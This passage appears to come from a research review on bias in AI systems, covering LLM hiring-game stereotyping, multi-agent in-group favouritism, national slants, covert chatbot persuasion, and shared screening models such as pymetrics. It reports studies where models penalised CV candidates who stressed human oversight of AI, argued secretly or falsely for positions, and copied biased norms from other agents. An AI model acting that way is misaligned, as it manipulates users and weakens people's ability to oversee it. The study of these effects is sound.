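The evidence is less clear for some models. If a model stratified completely but matched groups to jobs at random in each game, a given group would get the same type of job in about a quarter of pairs of games, and the variation would be about 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30 when answering directly, and o3 scored 0.48. Since both stratified almost completely, the same groups must have received the same jobs more often than they would by chance.

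A check for earlier associations supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues asked most of the models to fill single vacancies with no hiring history, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. Each model's pooled choices had an index between 0.03 and 0.23, which the researchers regard as low because random assignment scores 0.25. But that benchmark is for 40 hires, and random assignment would score only about 0.02 for the 400 choices in this check. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, so it may have started with a slight bias that the game then increased. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.04 in the check and varied more between games, is a better example of a newly formed bias.

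### Why newer models stratified more

Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones stratified more. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which was therefore about as even-handed as a lottery. (Haiku is a smaller model as well as an older one, so this comparison doesn't isolate age.)

Newer and larger models usually do better on BBQ, a standard test of bias in answering questions. Yet models with better BBQ scores tended to stratify more in the hiring game. The two tests measure different abilities. BBQ asks separate questions about familiar social groups, and developers can train a model not to answer them with stereotypes. There are no existing stereotypes of the Tufa for a model to avoid, and the hiring game rewards players for noticing patterns in their own results.

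Wu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models stratify because they infer more from past outcomes. A weak model may choose almost at random, which spreads the jobs across groups. A stronger one hires another Tufa doctor after the last one did well. That would be sensible if the groups differed, but one or two hires are very little evidence that they do.

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the hiring game with later models, so it isn't clear whether the trend has continued.

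### Did the models do anything wrong?

A critic could say the models didn't form prejudices. Because the groups are equal, every way of assigning the jobs has the same expected total of 36 successes from 40 hires. A model that always picks Tufa doctors therefore loses no points, and it would gain none by exploring. Nobody told it to treat the groups alike, so it broke no instruction. On this view, the game shows only that models don't consider how jobs are shared out unless someone asks them to.

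Wu and colleagues in effect reply that the stated goal was incomplete. A mayor who asks for good hires presumably doesn't want ancestry to decide who becomes a doctor or a janitor. A weak model may satisfy this unstated wish by accident, but a model that pursues the stated goal better is less likely to. The model also had no basis for concluding that its choices did not lead to worse hires, because it had never properly compared the groups.

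A model that never considers Weki applicants for doctors' posts treats them with prejudice, whatever it "believes". The critic is right, though, that the game does not prove hostility, or even a firm belief about the groups.

The researchers also tried a version in which the groups really differed. Each was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success, and had an 85%, 80% or 75% chance at the others. After the game, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models named the right group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 did not improve their accuracy.

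This result is weaker than it looks. Forty rounds contain about ten vacancies of each type, or two or three tries per group, which is too few to reliably tell 90% from 85%. Still, the result means that the models' hiring patterns did not reflect knowledge of which groups were better at which jobs.

### What reduced the bias

Asking models to reason before answering lowered the index for most of them, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, made no reliable difference to three of the four models tested, and the fourth still stratified more than people did.

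Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% worked better, because a player whose choices keep failing has a reason to try someone else. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned step by step, but was still 1.23 when it did not. Real jobs are rarely that hard to fill, so the researchers asked GPT-4o what share of people could succeed in each job and used its estimates, which ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o's index was then 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without it, both well above what a lottery would produce.

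Giving the model more information about each person also helped. In the refugee version, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The extra details give a model other ways to explain why someone succeeded or failed. This matters for real hiring, where a CV contains much more than the name of a group. But the problem remained in Gemini and Claude, whose index stayed at around 0.7.

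The most effective change was to reward variety. Telling a model to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, worked only some of the time. In the version that worked best, the mayor added a bonus to the point for a good hire. The bonus was 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of people from the same group the player had already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a given type of job earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Over 40 rounds, a player who spread the groups evenly would collect about 27 bonus points, compared with about 12 for a player who gave each group its own type of job. Almost every model then scored below the lottery's 0.25, although Gemini remained biased.

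The bonus supports the reply to the critic, because changing the goal changed the models' behaviour. But Wu and colleagues found that rewarding variety reduced the number of successful hires when each group really was suited to a different type of job. An employer would need to explore to learn whether apparent differences were real, but would also need to know that before deciding how much to explore.

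### Records and expectations that confirm themselves

The same problem arises wherever an institution collects data only where it has chosen to look. Wu and colleagues cite Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 work on predictive policing as an example of how repeated patrols in areas with high recorded crime can lead to disproportionate arrests of minorities.

Two hypothetical districts have equal crime, but by chance police records show 12 offences in the south and 10 in the north. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one offence. After 100 days, the records show 112 offences in the south and 10 in the north. They now appear to strongly support the program's forecast of more crime in the south, although the two districts have the same amount.

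This example is deliberately extreme. Residents also report burglaries and assaults, which gives police some information about places they don't patrol. The loop should be stronger for offences that police mostly discover on their own, such as drug possession. Dividing recorded offences by hours of patrol would help correct the figures, but only if the police sometimes patrol the north.

In the hiring game and the policing example, the belief about the group is false, so better data could expose it. In 1993, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described a harder case, in which a belief about a group becomes true because employers hold it. Members of the group invest less in skills if they expect employers to reject them anyway, and employers then correctly observe that fewer of them are skilled.

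A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen to two groups with the same abilities. A job is worth $10,000 to any worker. Training costs range from almost nothing to $10,000, spread evenly across workers. Employers can't see who has trained, so they give a test. Trained workers get a clear pass 40% of the time and an unclear result 60% of the time. Untrained workers get a clear fail 80% of the time and an unclear result 20% of the time. Employers hire someone with an unclear result only if there is at least a 75% chance that the person has trained.

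Suppose employers hire people from the first group when their results are unclear. A trained worker is then certain to get the job, while an untrained one has a 20% chance. Training is therefore worth 80% of $10,000, or $8,000, and the 80% of the group who can train for less than that do so. Among those with unclear results, 92% have trained, so the employers are right to hire them.

Suppose employers reject everyone in the second group whose result is unclear. A trained worker now has only a 40% chance of getting the job, and an untrained one has no chance. That makes training worth $4,000, so 40% of the group trains. Among those with unclear results, 67% have trained, which is below the employers' threshold, so rejecting them also looks justified.

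An AI system trained on accurate records of these workers would learn that members of the second group are less likely to have the skills. The prediction would be correct, and it would help keep the difference in place. More exploration could break the pattern, but a few trial hires wouldn't be enough. Employers would have to accept unclear results from the second group for long enough, and publicly enough, that its members expected training to pay.

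### When models learn from one another

A model in the hiring game learns only from its own choices. Developers increasingly build systems in which several models work together, where bias can also spread through conversation. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace whose employees were AI agents known only by numbers. In each round, every agent received a random task and had an 80% chance of completing it, regardless of the task. The agents then discussed the results and, at the end, judged who suited which job.

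Within a single run, agents came to link certain colleagues strongly with certain jobs. Averaged over all runs, the links were almost even, so the agents had not started out with these opinions. When an AI boss assigned tasks based on past results, an index of role stereotyping averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.7 under random assignment, and the agents agreed with one another more.

These opinions were about individuals, not groups, so they are closer to undeserved reputations than to prejudice. Guo and Xu also report that 99% to 100% of runs contained stereotypes. But a language model made that judgement, and it found stereotypes in nearly every run whether or not there was a boss, so we can't learn much from its figures about what causes them.

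Interaction can also produce a shared preference that individual models don't seem to have. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. Whole groups still settled on a single letter.

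When the choice was between Q and M, the models showed no reliable preference on their first move. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M 50.8% of the time. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents ended up agreeing on M much more often than on Q, because of how agents reacted to repeated mismatches. After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter, which favoured neither letter. After two, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time. Other agents then met M more often and adopted it, until everyone used it.

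These agents were therefore "individually unbiased" only in their first move. Each already tended to favour M after certain histories, which a test without any history could not detect. Interaction brought out this tendency and led every agent to favour M.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and the best strategy, which is to repeat a successful choice. A model trained on research about such games might reproduce its findings. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that recognising the game could explain why agents agree on a letter, but not the collective bias that makes them agree on M more often than Q, or why the favoured letter differs between models. The reply is convincing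 on this point, but it doesn't explain what causes the models' uneven reactions.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found similar effects with words for social groups instead of letters. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" more often. Llama agents individually leaned towards "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

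The researchers ran these large simulations with response probabilities they had extracted from the models. Agreeing on a word to win points is also very different from treating a person worse. In practice, a developer who tested one copy of the model could predict the wrong outcome for a group of copies.

The best evidence on in-group bias in recent models comes from Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They then made test decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves. Before the agents had any shared history, the group label produced only a small bias, typically about 2 points out of 10. After ten rounds, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group more than they had with the label alone, and they extended this stronger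 favouritism to strangers with the same label.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. Chen then gave agents invented histories to find out what they would copy. The table shows how many more points the agents gave to their own group than to the other. A negative number means they favoured the other group.

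| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents copied what they had seen other agents do. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 seemed fair in live play because they and their partners began by splitting evenly, which gave them no favouritism to copy. If they were placed among agents that favour their own side, they would probably do the same, so a test using only copies of the same model would miss the problem. Opus 5.5 readily copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own, which suggests that a model can resist a biased norm.

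Agents could also judge others by their behaviour instead of their group. When a member of their own group had been stingy to them and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, at least when the labels were hidden. The four smallest still favoured their own group. Models can't judge by past behaviour in the hiring game, because each applicant is new and the model knows only their group.

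## Could AI spread chauvinism and false beliefs among the public?

When AI agents copy favouritism from one another, the harm may stay inside one company's software. But a model's favouritism could also reach the public, because people ask chatbots about the news and have them polish their posts. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) calls AI "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias" and warns that it passes bias on to people.

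AI can spread chauvinism this way only if models' output favours some groups over others and people adopt the views in it. Researchers have tested both conditions, but nearly always separately.

### "We are" and "They are"

The broadest test of in-group bias in model-written text is *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues. They had 77 language models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

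Of these models, 56 could continue the words "We are" or "They are" without further instructions. Their odds of writing a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and their odds of writing a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that 56% of the "We are" sentences were.) In human writing from the web, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%. On average, the models were therefore more biased than people, but most individual models did not differ detectably from the human average.

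Most of the 56 models were raw text predictors, which few members of the public use. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations usually showed less bias, and several showed none that the test could detect. The researchers also looked at records of real conversations, in which chatbots were less hostile to outsiders than their users were, on one measure. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the odds of a negative sentence about "them" were 57% higher in what the chatbots wrote and 158% higher in what their users wrote.

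The "we" in these sentences often refers to no particular group. Companies publish many sentences such as "We are a leading provider" online, so some of the warmth may come from advertising. The test shows a pattern in language, which is quite different from contempt for a real group.

Training data strongly affects this habit. When the researchers fine-tuned several older models on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. They then removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the posts and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. Its bias was about the same as before fine-tuning, or lower.

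### National favouritism

AI models don't simply absorb the patriotism of the country that built them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones on two standard surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like American people than like Chinese people. Putting the questions in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference. This is probably because all these models learned from largely the same internet text, much of it American. However, a model can share American values without ranking America above other countries.

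Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, came closer to measuring favouritism. They tested four models, including Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one test, they had each model vote on 66 failed resolutions as the representative of a permanent member, then compared its votes with the real ones. Across five tests, the models tended to portray the United States, Britain and France more favourably than the chosen baselines justified, and China and Russia less favourably.

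Comparing the models with real votes is a strength of this design, because a model that correctly predicts a Russian no vote does not count as biased. Another test lacks this safeguard. The researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the model that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country had probably cast it. The models mostly named Russia, but this may be a sensible guess rather than bias, since Russia and the Soviet Union have cast more vetoes than any other member.

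In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked at what stage of training national favouritism appears. They compared seven models before and after fine-tuning, which they call post-training. They gave the models invented incidents between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a neighbour's military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, and they also swapped the countries' roles. They based their results on the 31 of 79 incidents where switching the question from "more" to "less" usually switched the country chosen, as it should if a model really favours one country.

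Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. But chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. The models were also small, and they may have had preferences before post-training that a multiple-choice question failed to bring out. The Qwen result is good evidence that post-training can create national favouritism, but the evidence that it usually favours the developer's side is weak.

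One Qwen model favoured China strongly, while a later one leaned against it on the Security Council records. Because both the versions and the tests differ, a single benchmark is a poor guide to which country a model favours. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on historical events that American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts describe differently. The models favoured particular national narratives, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

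### Slants that somebody adds

None of these tests shows that anyone wanted a model to favour a country. A model can inherit favouritism from its training text or from the people who rate its answers. An owner or a government can also add a slant on purpose, even if the data contain no prejudice.

The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Editing a few lines of text was enough to alter what Grok told a huge number of users, though the change was so crude that users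 soon noticed.

Slants can be harder to spot, and their origin harder to establish. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) audited a feature on the social network X that has Grok explain other people's posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations were more likely to support the position of a pro-life post than that of a pro-choice post. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model. They did not show that X intended it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether such an instruction was careless or deliberate.

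The same problem arises with governments. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (Huang, Lin et al., 2025), a study from Taiwan AI Labs, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. The model's answers contained Chinese state propaganda most often in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, less often in Traditional Chinese, and almost never in English. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so deliberate tuning is plausible. But a model trained on censored mainland text could show the same pattern without any tuning.

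### Favouring AI, and favouring humans

Models can also favour writing by other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. They also asked people, since AI might simply write better descriptions. The table shows how often models and people chose the item described by GPT-4.

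| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people took part, and the models are now old. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), a response to a published critique, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues pointed out that professionals had typically written the product descriptions and paper abstracts, so the models were not merely rejecting careless prose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found a similar preference when models judged CVs. The preference persisted after the researchers controlled for quality and was stronger in larger models.

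Models may also favour people who trust AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraphs of 566 real CVs so that the same candidate sounded trusting, neutral or sceptical about AI, or didn't mention it. Seven models compared the versions in pairs. Every model preferred the trusting candidate to the sceptical one, by 42 to 81 percentage points. When the choice was between trusting and neutral, GPT-4o preferred the trusting version by 37 points, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by 34. The models consistently penalised only the sceptics, whose CVs simply stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge.

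The researchers warn that companies which hire this way could end up with leaders who don't question AI. To test this, they simulated company boards with GPT-4o. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, while boards told to be sceptical approved 14.9%. The simulation is weak evidence of how real directors would vote, because no people took part and a model told to trust AI will naturally act as if it does.

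It would be a stretch to call any of this chauvinism on the part of AI, because a model may choose a familiar style without representing its author as one of "us". Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which polished prose makes the product seem better. Even so, people who can't or won't write with AI could lose out.

Bias towards humans over other animals is a kind of chauvinism that most people share. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models about a thousand statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% of them morally wrong. When some models were also given sentences about killing or eating animals to continue, they generally complied for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for animals such as cats, dogs and dolphins.

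Whether these answers are prejudiced depends on a moral question about animals that the benchmark takes as settled. The comparisons with people are more informative, but their results are mixed. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, Americans averaged about 3.6 for speciesism and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. Asked whether to give medicine to a human or an equally intelligent chimpanzee, people favoured the human and the models had no preference. But in a hypothetical choice between two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. The researchers tentatively suggest that models give more weight to intelligence than to species. They did not test whether talking to a model changes people's views of animals.

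### How well chatbots persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

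The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive won up to £1,000. Many of the debaters later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
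| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practice against AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When AI was restricted to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters who had practised, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that false arguments can still persuade people.

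The effect extended to donations. People who talked to an AI about Save the Children gave an average of 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than the control group, compared with 7 pence more for people who talked to professional fundraisers.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

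Other experiments also show that a political conversation with AI can change opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved US voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

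### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones, and 3,160 US voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do so briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others had the ordinary version, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

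Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread in people's answers). One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect of the covert argument on a vote could be zero.

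This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

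Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder might influence each user more but lose some users.

The experiment covered one policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive ones. A prejudice built into a model could have more influence because it might affect answers on many subjects over several years, or less because the model would not be trying to convince anyone. It could also matter more when people raise a subject themselves. Earlier in the same study, some participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

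Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use persuasive models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. The lack of evidence matters, but less than Tadepalli suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with the public, and an outsider would struggle to measure whether these conversations change anyone's mind.

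### Small edits to many posts

AI can also influence people's opinions by editing the posts they read. For more than two years, the professional network LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to make similar edits to posts about contested topics and told them to keep the author's meaning. The edited posts still tended to lean one way, for instance towards gun control and against atheism.

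To work out what this might do to a whole network, the researchers used a mathematical model in which an opinion runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions they see in other people's posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. A high *λ* therefore means a stubborn person. In the simplest version, AI edits every post and changes an opinion *x* to

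*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

where *ν* is the opinion towards which the AI pulls and *m* is the share of the author's own opinion that survives.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI pulls towards 0.8, and *m* is 0.9. One edit changes 0.5 to 0.53. But readers shift a little towards what they see, write slightly more favourable posts, and have those edited too. Opinion settles at the value *x* for which

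*x* = 0.5*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(0.9*x* + 0.08)

If *λ* is 0.2, this gives 0.586, so the shift is almost three times that of a single edit. If *λ* is 0.5, it gives 0.527, slightly less than a single edit. So whether the network amplifies the AI's slant depends on how stubborn people are. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations using data from real social networks, but they calculated the opinions from equations rather than measuring them in users whose posts an AI had edited.

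### Agreeable chatbots and the lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots might spread chauvinism more by agreeing with people who already hold chauvinist views than by converting others. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and thought it was unbiased.

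*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found otherwise. Its participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. Trying to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but trying to strengthen them had no detectable effect. Perhaps confident people have little room to become more confident, or the chatbots in the different studies supported people in different ways. Until someone explains the disagreement, it is safer to say that agreeable chatbots can entrench opinions under some conditions than that they generally do.

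If they do, the effect might build up over successive models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which models repeat common beliefs back to the people whose writing trains the next models. Each round would make those beliefs more common, until a society may find it hard to abandon even a false one.

Qiu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with simulations and with records of real conversations with GPT models, in which the diversity of ideas dropped after new versions came out. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but a change in who was using the chatbots, or for what, could also have caused it. Less diverse conversations also don't show that users came to hold false beliefs.

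The evidence for this loop is stronger where models learn from people than where people learn from models. Models that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on partisan posts became far more hostile to "them". But the same research found that ordinary chatbot training tends to reduce such hostility, so developers can interrupt the loop at this point. In the other direction, AI's influence on people faded over several months, which counts against lock-in, though people who consult a chatbot every day would not go months without exposure.

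### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Persuasive AI can also weaken false beliefs. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it, responding to the reasons each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs.

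Later trials support the finding. Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that dialogues with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Chatbots can also weaken prejudices. They cite earlier research in which conversations with AI changed even deeply ingrained ones.

But AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others, and in several experiments it was allowed to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

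The false side had some disadvantages. Participants were more likely to change their minds substantially when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a theory had little effect on them. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. But these safeguards depend on the company that runs the model, so they offer little protection if that company wants to spread a false belief.

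### From a biased model to a biased public

Researchers have directly measured models' outputs and people's responses to deliberate persuasion. The claim that a model's own favouritism makes the public more chauvinist is an inference from these two kinds of evidence. In nearly all the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model what to argue, usually about a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. A model that has merely absorbed a warmer tone towards one country has no such instruction, and its users may never ask about that country. The closest direct evidence is the laboratory finding that people pick up stereotypes from biased pictures and advice, but it covers minutes rather than years.

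Researchers have so far only inferred lock-in and the spread of slanted edits through a network from simulations, equations and indirect signs. An experiment like the one on basic income could provide the missing measurement of how inherited national bias affects users' opinions. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot with a known national bias or one without it, then ask both groups some months later what they thought of the countries concerned.

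## Who is shut out when many employers use the same screening model?

A biased hiring model can harm people directly by rejecting them at every employer that uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the writer Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition.

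Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. If a shared model misjudges an applicant, as happened to the women who applied to the fifty invented companies, every employer using it may make the same mistake.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on how this affects real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for many large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the study but could not veto its findings.

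### How pymetrics screened applicants

Employers sent applicants to pymetrics' website to play 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks.

Each client chose at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their game results from random profiles in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and the rest "do not recommend".

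On average, the model marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". A position attracted about 2,400 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat that label as a rejection.

The model is in effect trained to recognise people who already work at the company, which is a proxy for being good at the job. It compares them with random profiles, not with people who had failed at the job, so it could learn any trait that set the staff apart, whether or not that trait helped them do their work. If most of the staff were white, a style of play slightly more common among white people could raise an applicant's score.

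Pymetrics tried to prevent this. Wilson et al. (2021), who audited the company with its cooperation, report that it was supposed to abandon a model if it could not find a version that passed its fairness test.

### Why the overall figures looked fair

Across all applications combined, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is well above four fifths (0.80). Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

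The four-fifths rule is meant for individual jobs, which is also how people apply, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance, they also applied a correction that limits false alarms. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

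| Applicants | Applications recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

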